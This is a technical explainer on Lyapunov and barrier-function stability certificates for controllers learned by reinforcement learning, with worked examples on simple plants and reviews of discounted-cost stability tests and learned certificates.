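# Stability certificates for control policies learned by reinforcement learning

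## Closed loops, stability and Lyapunov functions

A stability certificate is a mathematical object whose properties, once checked, prove that a controlled system returns to rest after a disturbance. The best-known kind is the Lyapunov function, which Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. It is a function of the system's state that, like stored energy, keeps falling until the system is at rest. Control engineers have relied on such functions for most of a century, mostly for controllers whose formulas fit on one line. Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error, usually in the form of a neural network, and ordinary training does not produce a certificate. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) calls this lack of formal guarantees a fundamental barrier to using learned controllers on real robots, however well they perform in simulation.

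### The plant, the policy and the closed loop

The plant is the physical or simulated system that someone wants to control: a drone, say, or a cart balancing a pole. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, that fixes what the plant will do next under a given action u. The policy π is the rule that maps the state to the action, u = π(x). In discrete time the plant moves in steps,

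x⁺ = f(x, u),

where x⁺ is the state one step later. In continuous time it follows a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the state's rate of change. Substituting the policy for the action leaves a system with no free input, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), and this combined system is the closed loop. Stability is a property of the closed loop and never of the policy alone, since the same network can steady one plant and destabilise another.

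An equilibrium is a state in which the closed loop stays once it is there. By convention, it is at the origin of the coordinates. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) states the assumptions this requires: the policy outputs zero action at the origin, and the plant stays there under zero action. A trained network may not meet the first assumption exactly. If it outputs a small nonzero action at the target, the closed loop comes to rest slightly off target, if it rests at all, and any stability proof has to be about that resting point instead.

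A scalar example already has most of the features that matter:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with u = −0.7x clipped to the interval [−1, 1].

With zero action, the state grows by 20 per cent per step. The policy's action opposes the state and is proportional to it, but its magnitude is capped at 1, a limit it reaches when |x| is 1/0.7, about 1.43. Below that threshold x⁺ = 0.5x, so the state halves at each step. Above it, x⁺ = 1.2x − 1 for positive x, and negative states behave symmetrically. At x = 5 the growth cancels the largest possible action, so 5 and, by symmetry, −5 are equilibria as well as 0. A state starting at 4.9 falls to 4.88, then 4.856, and leaves the saturated region after 20 steps. A state starting at 5.1 rises to 5.12, then 5.144, and continues to grow without bound.

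The Lipschitz constant measures how steep such maps are. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, call a function g Lipschitz on a set if some number L satisfies ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the set. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant on that set. The clipped policy has a constant of 0.7. The closed loop has a constant of 0.5 near zero but 1.2 on the whole line, so two saturated states can move farther apart while both get closer to zero, as when 4 and 4.1 become 3.8 and 3.92. A closed-loop constant below 1 is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The constant is hard to compute for a neural network, so engineers mostly work with upper bounds.

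### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

A reinforcement learning algorithm tries out actions on the plant, or far more often on a simulation of it, and records a reward after each step, or equivalently a cost ℓ(x, u). It looks for the policy with the lowest discounted total

J(x₀) = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γℓ(x₁, u₁) + γ²ℓ(x₂, u₂) + …,

in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. For a fixed policy, J as a function of the starting state is the value function. It obeys the recursion J(x) = ℓ(x, π(x)) + γJ(x⁺), so an algorithm can estimate it from single recorded steps, by adjusting the estimate until both sides agree on the data. Actor–critic methods, which Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, place at the centre of their account of safe learning, train two networks together.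 One (the critic) estimates the value function or a close relative of it; the other (the actor) is the policy, and the algorithm shifts it towards actions with a lower estimated cost. During training the policy picks actions partly at random in order to explore. At test time, as Long and colleagues note, only the most likely action of the final policy counts, and this justifies treating the policy as a deterministic function. The value function that comes with it is an obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function, though discounting gets in the way.

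### Kinds of stability

In the standard discrete-time definitions, which Bof and colleagues collect, the origin is stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within distance δ of the origin always stays within distance ε of it. The origin is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. The definition requires stability as well as convergence because in some systems every trajectory converges to the origin, but some that start arbitrarily close to it first move far away from it.

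Exponential stability adds a speed. It requires positive constants k and λ such that

‖x(t)‖ ≤ k‖x(0)‖e^(−λt)

for all starting states within some distance of the origin. The clipped example satisfies this near zero with k = 1 and a factor of one half per step. Further out the guarantee weakens. On |x| ≤ 4 the state shrinks by at least 5 per cent a step, and on |x| ≤ 4.9 by as little as 0.4 per cent, so the rate that one can promise depends on how large a region the promise has to cover.

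The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. Here it is the open interval (−5, 5). No other policy could enlarge it, because at 5 or above even the full push cannot reduce the state. Stability is global when the region of attraction is the whole state space, so global stability is impossible for this plant with this actuator.

The analysis so far covers a single disturbance with none after it. For disturbances that keep arriving, control theorists use the L2 gain, which is the square root of the worst-case ratio of output energy to input energy when the system starts at rest. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time. In our example, adding a disturbance w at every step gives x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with w as the input and x as the output. While the state remains in the unsaturated band, the gain is 2, so a constant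 disturbance of 0.1 eventually holds the state at 0.2. But a single disturbance of 6 throws the state out of the region of attraction, and the output energy then grows without limit, so no finite gain covers disturbances of every size.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Write the closed loop as x⁺ = F(x). A Lyapunov function on a region D around the origin is a continuous function V with

V(0) = 0, and every other x in D satisfies V(x) > 0 and V(F(x)) < V(x).

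The last of these is the decrease condition. If such a V exists, the origin is asymptotically stable. In continuous time the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0, which means that V decreases along the motion. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, describes the method's strength as establishing stability without solving the system's equations. It is enough to check a single step from each state rather than an endless trajectory.

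To prove this, let S be a sublevel set, the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c, where c is small enough that S is bounded and lies inside D. If x is in S, then V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ c, so F(x) is also in S. By induction, no trajectory that starts in S leaves it. Along such a trajectory, V keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit v. Suppose v were positive. The trajectory would then stay in the part of S where V ≥ v. This set is closed and bounded and excludes the origin, so the one-step drop in V has a smallest value d > 0 on it. V would fall by at least d at every step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. Hence v = 0 and the state converges to the origin.

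For the clipped example, V = x² works as a Lyapunov function. In the unsaturated band, V falls from x² to 0.25x² at each step. In saturation with positive x, V falls when (1.2x − 1)² < x², that is, when x < 5. By symmetry, the decrease condition holds exactly when 0 < |x| < 5. Every interval [−a, a] with a < 5 is therefore a sublevel set of the required kind, and the union of these intervals is the whole region of attraction.

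That exact match is lucky. The function that equals x² for positive x and 4x² for negative x is also a valid Lyapunov function and decreases in the same places, but its sublevel sets are the lopsided intervals [−a/2, a], and the largest ones that fit certify only (−2.5, 5). A start at −4 satisfies the decrease condition and does converge, but this V doesn't prove it. A learned certificate has the same limitation: it covers only sublevel sets that lie entirely within the set where V decreases, not that whole set. In two or more dimensions, a trajectory can leave D while V keeps decreasing. In discrete time, S must also include every state with V ≤ c, however far away, because one step can jump across a gap.

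The theorem alone also gives little information about how fast trajectories converge. Between |x| = 0.1 and |x| = 4.9, the smallest one-step drop in x² is 0.0075, so the argument above shows only that a trajectory from 4.9 comes within 0.1 of zero in at most 3,200 steps, when it actually takes 24. Stronger conditions give a rate. Bof and colleagues show that the origin is exponentially stable if V(x) ≤ a‖x‖² and V drops by at least b‖x‖² at each step. Each step then multiplies V by at most 1 − b/a, which is 0.25 in the unsaturated band, where a = 1 and b = 0.75. The continuous-time counterpart in *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) bounds V above and below by multiples of a power of ‖x‖ and requires a decay rate proportional to the same power.

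Many papers write the decrease condition with ≤ in place of <. This weaker condition alone proves that trajectories stay near the origin, and Kushwaha and Biron point out that proving convergence then typically takes a further argument, usually LaSalle's theorem. The theorem says that if trajectories cannot leave a closed, bounded set, those that start in it approach the largest invariant set on which V stays constant. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction momentarily stops falling whenever its velocity is zero, but the only place near the bottom where the pendulum can remain motionless is the bottom itself, so it settles there.

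### Stable systems have Lyapunov functions, but no recipe finds them

Converse theorems show that stability implies the existence of a Lyapunov function. In Kellett's account, Lyapunov proved the linear case, José Luis Massera gave the first such result for asymptotic stability, and by the end of the 1950s mathematicians had settled most of the question for ordinary differential equations. In discrete time, according to Kellett's survey, a smooth Lyapunov function exists exactly when the stability is robust to small perturbations of the dynamics, and a continuous closed-loop map is enough to ensure this. The usual neural networks are continuous, so if one stabilizes a continuous plant, a smooth Lyapunov function exists.

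The obstacle is visible in the proofs. For an exponentially stable system, Bof and colleagues define V(x) as the sum of ‖x(t)‖² over the first N steps of the trajectory that starts at x. One step later the sum has lost its first term and gained a new last one, so

V(F(x)) − V(x) = ‖x(N)‖² − ‖x(0)‖²,

and this is negative once N is large enough for the trajectory to have shrunk. The construction is correct and of almost no help in a search. Evaluating V takes the system's own trajectories, and choosing N takes a bound on how fast they shrink, which is the thing to prove. Kellett compares the situation to Shannon's channel coding theorem, which establishes that codes reaching a certain capacity exist without supplying one.

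For a linear system x⁺ = Ax, a Lyapunov function is easy to find by choosing any positive definite matrix Q (symmetric, with all eigenvalues positive) and solving AᵀPA − P = −Q for P. A positive definite solution exists if and only if the system is asymptotically stable, and V(x) = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function. In the unsaturated band of the example, A = 0.5 and choosing Q = 0.75 gives P = 1, so V(x) = x² again. For small polynomial systems, computers can search for a polynomial V such that V and its rate of decrease are both sums of squares, which makes them nonnegative everywhere. A closed loop that contains a neural network is usually neither linear nor a small polynomial system.

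Mitrai and Tang (2026), in *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, give two reasons why finding a Lyapunov function is still hard in general: the conditions must hold at infinitely many points, and the function's form is not known in advance. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer to predict a Lyapunov function from a system. They made the training data by sampling Lyapunov functions at random and building a stable system around each one, and they checked every prediction with separate solvers. On random polynomial systems, the best models found a valid global Lyapunov function for 10.1 per cent, against 2.1 per cent for the best existing methods. On non-polynomial systems, for which no algorithm was available, the models found one for 12.7 per cent. No general method decides whether a given system is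 stable, so some of the systems that the models missed may have no Lyapunov function. Likewise, when a search for a certificate for a learned policy fails, the closed loop may be unstable, or it may be stable with a Lyapunov function outside the family searched.

### Reward, safety and stable training

A policy can score well without stabilising the plant, partly because of discounting. With γ = 0.5 and a cost of x² + u², applying no action to the example plant gives a total cost of x²(1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …), about 3.6x², which is finite even though the state diverges. Finite tests can also hide instability. Under the clipped policy, a state that starts at 5.001 has only reached 5.04 after 20 steps, but it is past 14 after 50. Averaging the score over many starting states hides such cases even better if few of those states lie near the edge. Stability does not imply a good score either. The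 policy u = −0.25x stabilises the plant near zero, with x⁺ = 0.95x, but its undiscounted cost is more than five times that of u = −0.7x.

Safety, in the sense that Kushwaha and Biron use, means that trajectories never enter a set of forbidden states. Suppose that the states between 2 and 3 are forbidden in the clipped example. From 4 the closed loop converges to zero as before, and passes through 2.93 on the way. Conversely, u = −0.2x gives x⁺ = x, which keeps every state between −3 and 3 in that range for ever and brings none of them to rest. The certificate for safety is a barrier function h, negative or zero on a safe set and positive outside it, that satisfies

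h(x⁺) ≤ (1 − η)h(x), for some η between 0 and 1.

A state with h ≤ 0 then has a successor with h ≤ 0. As in the first half of the Lyapunov proof, trajectories that start in this set stay in it, but they need not converge. Boffi and colleagues accordingly describe barrier functions as relaxations of Lyapunov functions. Any certified sublevel set of a Lyapunov function that contains no forbidden state is safe as well as stable. Much work called safe reinforcement learning gives a weaker guarantee than either kind of function, because it only bounds the expected total penalty. Kushwaha and Biron stress that such a bound does not keep every trajectory inside the safe set.

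Machine learning researchers also call training stable when the policy's parameters and scores settle down without swinging or collapsing. This describes the sequence of policies produced during learning, and it does not imply closed-loop stability, which is about the plant's motion under one of those policies. Training on the example plant could settle smoothly on u = −0.1x, and the state would then grow by 10 per cent a step.

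## When a value function proves stability

Whether a policy's value function J is also a Lyapunov function depends on the cost and the discount factor. If the cost ℓ is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, then so is J, and only the decrease condition remains to be checked. That condition can fail at some states, which can be found from the equation that defines J.

### Where the value function falls

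Solving the recursion J(x) = ℓ(x, π(x)) + γJ(x⁺), known as the Bellman equation, for J(x⁺) and subtracting J(x) gives

J(x⁺) − J(x) = ((1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x, π(x)))/γ.

So the value function falls exactly at states where the immediate cost exceeds (1 − γ)J(x). This holds for any fixed policy, optimal or not, whose value function is finite. Without discounting (γ = 1), the right-hand side is −ℓ, so a finite, continuous J is always a Lyapunov function.

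With discounting, (1 − γ)J(x) is a weighted average of all present and future costs, because the weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ², … add up to 1. J falls when the present step costs more than this average and rises when it costs less. For example, if a pendulum has tipped slightly further than its weak motor can hold, the policy has to let it fall and then swing it back up. The cost is low at first and high later, so J rises during the fall, even if the policy gets the pendulum upright every time.

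Setting γ to 1 would remove the problem, but discounting has two benefits. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) cites contractivity, meaning that each exact Bellman update of an estimated value function reduces its largest error to at most γ times its previous size. According to *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025), a small γ also lets an algorithm work with less data.

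### A plant with an exact threshold

The plant x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + u² is simple enough to solve completely. With no action the state doubles at every step. The optimal value function has the form J(x) = Px², and the optimal action minimises x² + u² + γP(2x + u)². Writing p for γP, the minimum is at u = −2px/(1 + p), and the closed loop is

x⁺ = 2x/(1 + p), where p is the positive root of p² + (1 − 5γ)p − γ = 0.

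Substituting the optimal action into the Bellman equation gives the equation for p. The state shrinks when p > 1, and p = 1 when γ = 1/3. The optimal policy therefore stabilises the plant if and only if γ > 1/3.

| γ | Growth factor per step | Immediate cost, as a multiple of x² | (1 − γ)J, as a multiple of x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.79 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.64 | 1.78 |
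| 0.9 | 0.42 | 3.49 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 3.62 | 0 |

At γ = 0.2 the optimal policy lets the state grow by 38 per cent a step, so an algorithm that solved this problem perfectly would return a destabilising policy. Holding the state still with u = −x costs 2x² at every step, for a discounted total of 2.5x². The optimal policy's total is only 2.24x² because it uses less control now, and the discount shrinks the growing costs that come later.

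In a linear plant of any dimension, a change of variables shows how unstable the closed loop can be while the discounted cost stays finite. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, multiply the state and action at step k by γ^(k/2), which removes the discount from the cost and turns the plant matrices A and B into √γA and √γB. The optimal policy therefore stabilises the scaled plant but may not stabilise the real one. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) similarly proves that, for linear policies with random exploration and under its assumptions, the discounted cost is finite if and only if √γ times the closed-loop matrix is stable. At γ = 0.99, a common choice in practice, the cost can be finite while the state grows by almost 0.5 per cent a step, or by a factor of about 150 over 1,000 steps.

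### Tests based on the value function

In the scalar example J is a multiple of x², so it falls exactly when the closed loop is stable. With more than one state variable, or with nonlinear dynamics, one needs a test. Gaitsgory and colleagues consider the optimal policy of a possibly nonlinear plant and ask for a constant C with

J(x) ≤ C · min over u of ℓ(x, u), and C < 1/(1 − γ).

Substituting this bound into the decrease identity shows that each step multiplies J by at most (C − 1)/(Cγ), which is less than 1. The test is useful because it needs only an upper bound on J, which any controller that works tolerably well provides. If some controller keeps the cost at step k below Kσᵏ times the minimum cost at the starting state, with σ < 1, then C can be set to K/(1 − γσ).

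This test requires a larger discount factor than stability does. For the scalar plant, the lowest-cost action at any state is no action, so the test becomes P < 1/(1 − γ), which holds only for γ above 3/4. Gaitsgory and colleagues therefore give a second version, which compares J with the cost of the action the policy actually takes. This version recovers the stability threshold of 1/3, but applying it requires knowing the policy.

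Even the second version of the test can miss a stable closed loop. In a two-dimensional example, Gaitsgory and colleagues find that the first version works for γ of at least 0.846 and the second for γ of at least 0.3342, while the closed loop is stable from about 0.311. At γ = 0.334, the closed loop's eigenvalues have modulus 0.949, so every trajectory converges, but the value function rises by 0.00269 in one step from a state they give. A rising value function therefore does not prove instability, although the second version misses only a narrow range of γ in this example.

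De Brusse and colleagues give an example in which the optimal policy stabilises the plant at many discount factors that stability tests fail to certify. Their two-dimensional plant is stable without control because the eigenvalues of A are 0.97 and −0.97. The optimal policy leaves it stable for a discount factor γ below 0.02, destabilises it for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, and stabilises it again above 0.12. A small increase in γ can therefore destabilise the plant, although a γ close enough to 1 always ensures stability in this linear setting. An earlier test, which compares the value function J with the cost of the policy's own action, certifies only γ ≥ 0.97 for this plant. A new sufficient condition in the same paper certifies stability down to γ = 0.30.

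De Brusse and colleagues also give an exact test, which searches for a Lyapunov function of the form γJ(x) + xᵀXx. The symmetric matrix X may have negative eigenvalues as long as the sum stays positive. Any quadratic Lyapunov function can be written this way by subtracting γJ to obtain X, so the test fails only if the closed loop is unstable. For the same reason, they acknowledge, it has no advantage over computing the eigenvalues when the closed-loop matrix is known. They intend it for cases where a learning algorithm supplies the value function. When the optimal policy destabilises the plant, they construct a stabilising linear policy with nearly the same cost.

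These results all assume an optimal policy, which training doesn't produce. Gaitsgory and colleagues calculate how much error the first test can tolerate. Let J be the optimal value function, and suppose that the policy's action makes ℓ + γJ(x⁺) exceed its minimum by at most δJ(x). Stability still holds if δ < 1/C − (1 − γ), which for the scalar plant at γ = 0.9 allows an error of 14 per cent of J. If the error does not shrink near the equilibrium, the trajectories reach a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and stay there but may not converge, which control theorists call practical stability.

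An inexact critic causes a similar problem. Suppose its estimate Ĵ satisfies the Bellman equation only up to an error e(x), so that Ĵ(x) = ℓ + γĴ(x⁺) + e(x). The change in Ĵ over a step then differs from the value given by the identity by −e(x)/γ. The cost and the value function both tend to zero near the equilibrium, so even a small constant error is larger than both of them close enough to it.

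### Adding a residual term

Some costs ignore part of the state. Suppose the cost of a cart depends on its position and on the motor force but not on its velocity. When the cart coasts through the target with the motor off, the immediate cost is zero but J is positive, and by the identity J rises. The remedy in Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, is to add a second function W that falls where the cost is blind. They assume that the plant is controllable at bounded cost and that the cost detects the state. The second assumption, as Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, state it, requires a nonnegative W that satisfies

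W(x⁺) − W(x) ≤ −α(‖x‖) + χ(ℓ(x, u)),

where α and χ are increasing functions that start at zero. If the cost is low while the state is far from the origin, W has to fall.

Postoyan and colleagues show semiglobal practical stability for general nonlinear plants, with the discount factor γ as the adjustable parameter. For any large ball of starting states and any small ball around the equilibrium, every trajectory from the large ball ends up in the small one if γ is close enough to 1. Stronger assumptions give stronger forms of stability. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) study random plants in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. They obtain recurrence instead of stability, which roughly means that trajectories keep coming back to a neighbourhood of the target but need not stay there.

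Gaitsgory and colleagues (2017) replace detectability with strict dissipativity, which requires a function λ such that adding λ(x) − γλ(x⁺) to the cost makes it positive away from the equilibrium. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for λ at the initial state, so the optimal trajectories don't change. The condition can hold even when the cost doesn't depend on the state. Their example is again x⁺ = 2x + u, now with cost u² and the state confined to [−1, 1]. Setting u = 0 gives zero cost but soon violates the constraint. The optimal closed loop is x⁺ = x/(2γ), which is stable for γ above 1/2.

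For linear plants with quadratic costs, a computer can search for the residual. Long and colleagues restate the result of Postoyan and colleagues, which comes down to finding a positive definite matrix S, and with it W(x) = xᵀSx, such that

W(x⁺) − W(x) ≤ ℓ(x, u) − a·J₁(x) for all x and u,

where J₁ is the undiscounted optimal value function and a is a positive number. Both sides are quadratic in x and u, so the condition says that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Engineers call this a linear matrix inequality, and semidefinite programming solves it efficiently. Now add the change in J. The identity contributes −ℓ/γ, which more than cancels the ℓ above, and a positive term (1 − γ)J/γ, which is at most (1 − γ)J₁/γ because discounting can only lower a total cost. Hence J + W changes by at most

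((1 − γ)/γ − a)·J₁(x),

and this is negative for every γ above 1/(1 + a).

For x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the method certifies stability only for γ above 0.809, although the true threshold is 1/3. Here J₁(x) = 4.236x². At u = 0 the inequality is 3S ≤ 1 − 4.236a, so making S as small as possible gives the best a, which approaches 1/4.236, or 0.236. The bound on γ is therefore 1/1.236, or 0.809. The residual doesn't improve this bound, because the cost already penalises the whole state. Most of the gap between 0.809 and 1/3 comes from requiring the inequality to hold for every action. At u = 0 the cost is only x², whereas the optimal policy at γ = 0.5 adds a control cost of 1.64x², and this control makes J fall.

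### Letting the function rise for a few steps

Long and colleagues loosen the decrease condition itself, with a definition that they take from work on model predictive control. Write x₁, x₂, …, x_M for the next M states of the closed loop from x. A generalized Lyapunov function is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

(1/M)(σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) < V(x)

at every x other than the origin. The weights σᵢ are nonnegative, may depend on x, and must average at least 1. With M = 1 and σ₁ = 1 this is the ordinary decrease condition.

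The condition implies that V falls below V(x) within M steps. If V(x₁), …, V(x_M) were all at least V(x), their weighted average would be too, because the weights average 1 or more. Repeating the argument from the state with the lower value gives a sequence of states with decreasing V, each at most M steps after the last. V may rise between these states, but if the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant L, the distance from the origin can grow by at most a factor of L per step. The excursions therefore shrink along with the sequence. The published proof assumes that a lower V means a smaller distance from the origin, which is not always true, but an argument with sublevel sets fixes this.

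The generalized condition can hold for a function that is not a Lyapunov function. Suppose the closed loop sends (a, b) to (2b, 0.3a), and let V = a² + b². From (0, 1) the state moves to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.6), so V goes from 1 to 4 to 0.36. V is not a Lyapunov function because it rises on the first step. But with M = 2 and weights 0.2 and 1.8, the weighted average of the next two values is 0.724, which is below the starting value of 1, and the generalized condition also holds at every other nonzero state.

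When the weights are constant, a generalized certificate contains an ordinary one. Define

W(x) = c₀V(x) + c₁V(x₁) + … + c_{M−1}V(x_{M−1}), with cᵢ = (σᵢ₊₁ + … + σ_M)/M.

The difference W(x₁) − W(x) equals the weighted average minus c₀V(x), which is negative because c₀ is at least 1. In the example, W(x) = V(x) + 0.9V(x₁), which falls from 4.6 to 4.32 to 1.66. Long and colleagues propose a different formula that uses powers of a small number β as coefficients, but it does not work in general. In this example, their formula requires β below 0.1, and the resulting sum rises from at most 1.4 to at least 4.

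W resembles the sum over future states that Bof and colleagues use to show that exponentially stable systems have Lyapunov functions. The multi-step condition allows a simpler V because the simulated steps account for some of the future behavior that V would otherwise have to capture. However, checking the condition requires following the plant through M steps instead of one.

For the scalar plant, Long and colleagues report that two steps with weights 1.54 and 0.46 lower the certified bound on γ from 0.809 to 0.623, and that further steps bring it towards 1/3. The plant is stable for all these values, but the theorem behind the bounds cannot be right as printed. One of its matrix inequalities has a minus sign in front of an auxiliary matrix S₂ where the proof needs a plus, so nothing limits the size of S₂. With weights 0 and 2, a very small residual and a large S₂, the printed conditions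 also certify γ = 0.2, where the state grows by 38 per cent a step. The bound of 0.623 is therefore reported but not established. Neither the general argument for multi-step decrease nor the experiments on nonlinear plants rely on this theorem.

### Tests on policies trained by reinforcement learning

For a trained policy with critic Ĵ, Long and colleagues use the candidate

V(x) = |Ĵ(x) − Ĵ(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²,

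where φ is a neural network with three layers of width 64 that plays the part of the residual. The absolute values and the last term make V zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, whatever the two networks output. Another network of the same size produces the weights σᵢ(x), and its final layer forces them to average exactly 1. Training starts from sampled states, simulates M steps of the closed loop from each, and penalises every state where the weighted average exceeds 0.98V(x). The policy itself stays fixed. The procedure needs a simulator but no equations for the plant.

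Long and colleagues tried this on two standard swing-up tasks. In the first, a motor has to bring a pendulum upright, but its torque is limited to one fifth of mgl (the pendulum's weight times its length), so the policy must swing the pendulum back and forth to gain momentum. Earlier certificates for this kind of task covered only a small neighbourhood of the upright position. In the second, a cart moves sideways to swing up a pole and then has to stop at a target position. The policies came from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), SAC (soft actor–critic) and TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model and value function. Training the certificate on one graphics card took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cartpole.

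On the pendulum, with M = 15, the generalized condition held at all 10,000 randomly sampled test states for policies from all three algorithms. On the cartpole, with M = 20, it held at all 1,000,000 test states for the SAC and TD-MPC policies. Long and colleagues left the PPO policy out of the cartpole test because it fails to stabilize the cartpole from some starting states. This was reasonable, since no certificate for that policy could be valid over the whole state space, but it means the perfect scores are for policies that already appeared to work.

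These test results are strong, but they are not proofs. Long and colleagues did not formally verify the certificates for the pre-trained policies, and a perfect score on samples limits how common violations can be but does not rule them out. The tests also exclude a ball around the equilibrium, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cartpole, because trained policies often settle near the target rather than on it. Even if the condition held at every state outside the ball, it would prove only that trajectories reach the ball and return whenever they leave it. The cartpole's ball is large enough to include a motionless cart 0.4 units from the target position with its pole upright.

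Long and colleagues report no comparison with a certificate learned from scratch, or with a one-step condition, for these policies, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to the value function and how much to the residual network and the 15 or 20 steps of simulation. The pendulum plots do show V rising and falling along trajectories before it declines, as expected when a policy has to swing away from the target to reach it.

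### Controllers trained with their certificates

The formally verified results in the same paper are for different controllers. Long and colleagues trained each policy and its Lyapunov function together, rather than starting from a policy learned by reinforcement learning. The training loss penalized violations of the generalized condition and included a term that enlarges the certified region. The policies are small networks with two or four layers of width 8, and for two of the three plants the Lyapunov function is a quadratic form. The weights in the generalized condition are constants chosen by grid search. After training, the neural-network verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the condition holds throughout a region.

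The certified region is a sublevel set S of V. Its volume for different numbers of steps was as follows.

| Plant | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking by a ground vehicle | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

Long and colleagues estimated the volumes from a million random points and averaged the results over ten trials. The pendulum's region more than doubles when the number of steps goes from one to three, but the regions for the other two plants grow by only about 10 per cent. The quadrotor has six state variables, the most of any plant in the paper, and its largest certified region fills about 4 per cent of the box the verifier examined.

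The verified pendulum is also much easier to control than the one in the sampling tests. Its motor can apply 6 newton-metres, about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts on it, so it can push the pendulum upright from any angle without first swinging it back and forth. The swing-up pendulum's motor can apply only a fifth of the largest torque from gravity. Together, the two sets of results do not formally prove stability for a swing-up policy.

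Unlike an ordinary one-step Lyapunov function, the multi-step condition does not guarantee that S is invariant. A trajectory that starts in S may leave it for a few steps before returning, and could reach a forbidden state just outside S. The verifier checks that the next M states remain in the larger box, and convergence from every point of S follows. Verification takes longer as M grows, because the verifier must bound several successive states and their weighted combination.

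Long and colleagues name three limitations of their method. They fix M before training and know of no way to find the smallest M that works for a given plant. They have not tried the method on high-dimensional systems such as humanoid robots or dexterous hands. Formally verifying a policy trained by reinforcement learning, together with a learned certificate and state-dependent weights, also remains computationally difficult with existing tools.

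## Training a policy alongside a Lyapunov function

A certificate can confirm that a finished policy keeps the closed loop stable, but if the loop is unstable, the policy has to change. Several algorithms, including CLF-RL and ContractionPPO for walking robots, therefore build a stability condition into training. Most of this work is model-free, meaning that the algorithm learns from recorded transitions without equations for the plant.

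### Switching among stable controllers

*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) describes an early method that guarantees stability regardless of what the algorithm learns. The designer builds a set of controllers that all lower the same Lyapunov function V, and the algorithm learns only which one to use in each state. Because V falls at every step whichever controller is active, every policy the algorithm can learn is stable. The guarantee also holds during training, when many of the choices are random.

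For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with actions clipped to [−1, 1], the set could contain u = −0.7x and u = −0.4x. Both lower x² at every nonzero state between −5 and 5, so any sequence of switches between them drives such a state to zero. Switching between controllers that are each stable on their own can still be unstable. For example, one controller might send the state (a, b) to (2b, 0) and another might send it to (0, 2a). Either one alone brings every state to rest within two steps, but alternating them from (0, 1) gives (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0), with the nonzero entry doubling at each step.

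The designer needs a Lyapunov function, and a good enough model to check it, before learning starts. The learned policy cannot outperform the best way of switching among the given controllers. Later methods avoid both restrictions by also learning the Lyapunov function, but they lose the guarantee.

### Lyapunov critics

A Lyapunov critic is a network that represents V and trains alongside the policy, usually next to the ordinary critic. POLYC, which Chang and Gao published in 2021, fits it to sampled transitions. In the notation used so far, the loss that Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, give for it is

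mean of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, (V(x⁺) − V(x))/Δt)] + V(0)²,

where Δt is the time between steps. The terms penalise negative values, increases along a transition, and a nonzero value at the target. A network that outputs zero everywhere makes all three vanish, so a zero loss proves nothing unless V is also positive away from the target.

The policy update adds a penalty for the same increases. Suppose again that x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with policy u = −kx, k = 0.1 and V = x². From x = 1 the next state is 1.1, so V rises by 0.21. The derivative of this rise with respect to k is −2 × 1.1 = −2.2, so a gradient step of size 0.05 increases k to 0.21. The next state is then 0.99 and V falls. The penalty and its gradient are now zero, so the penalty no longer changes the policy, even though the state shrinks by only 1 per cent a step. Many algorithms therefore require a minimum rate of decrease in V.

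This calculation used the plant's equation to find the derivative of x⁺ with respect to k. Model-free algorithms don't have that derivative, and they differ mainly in what they use instead.

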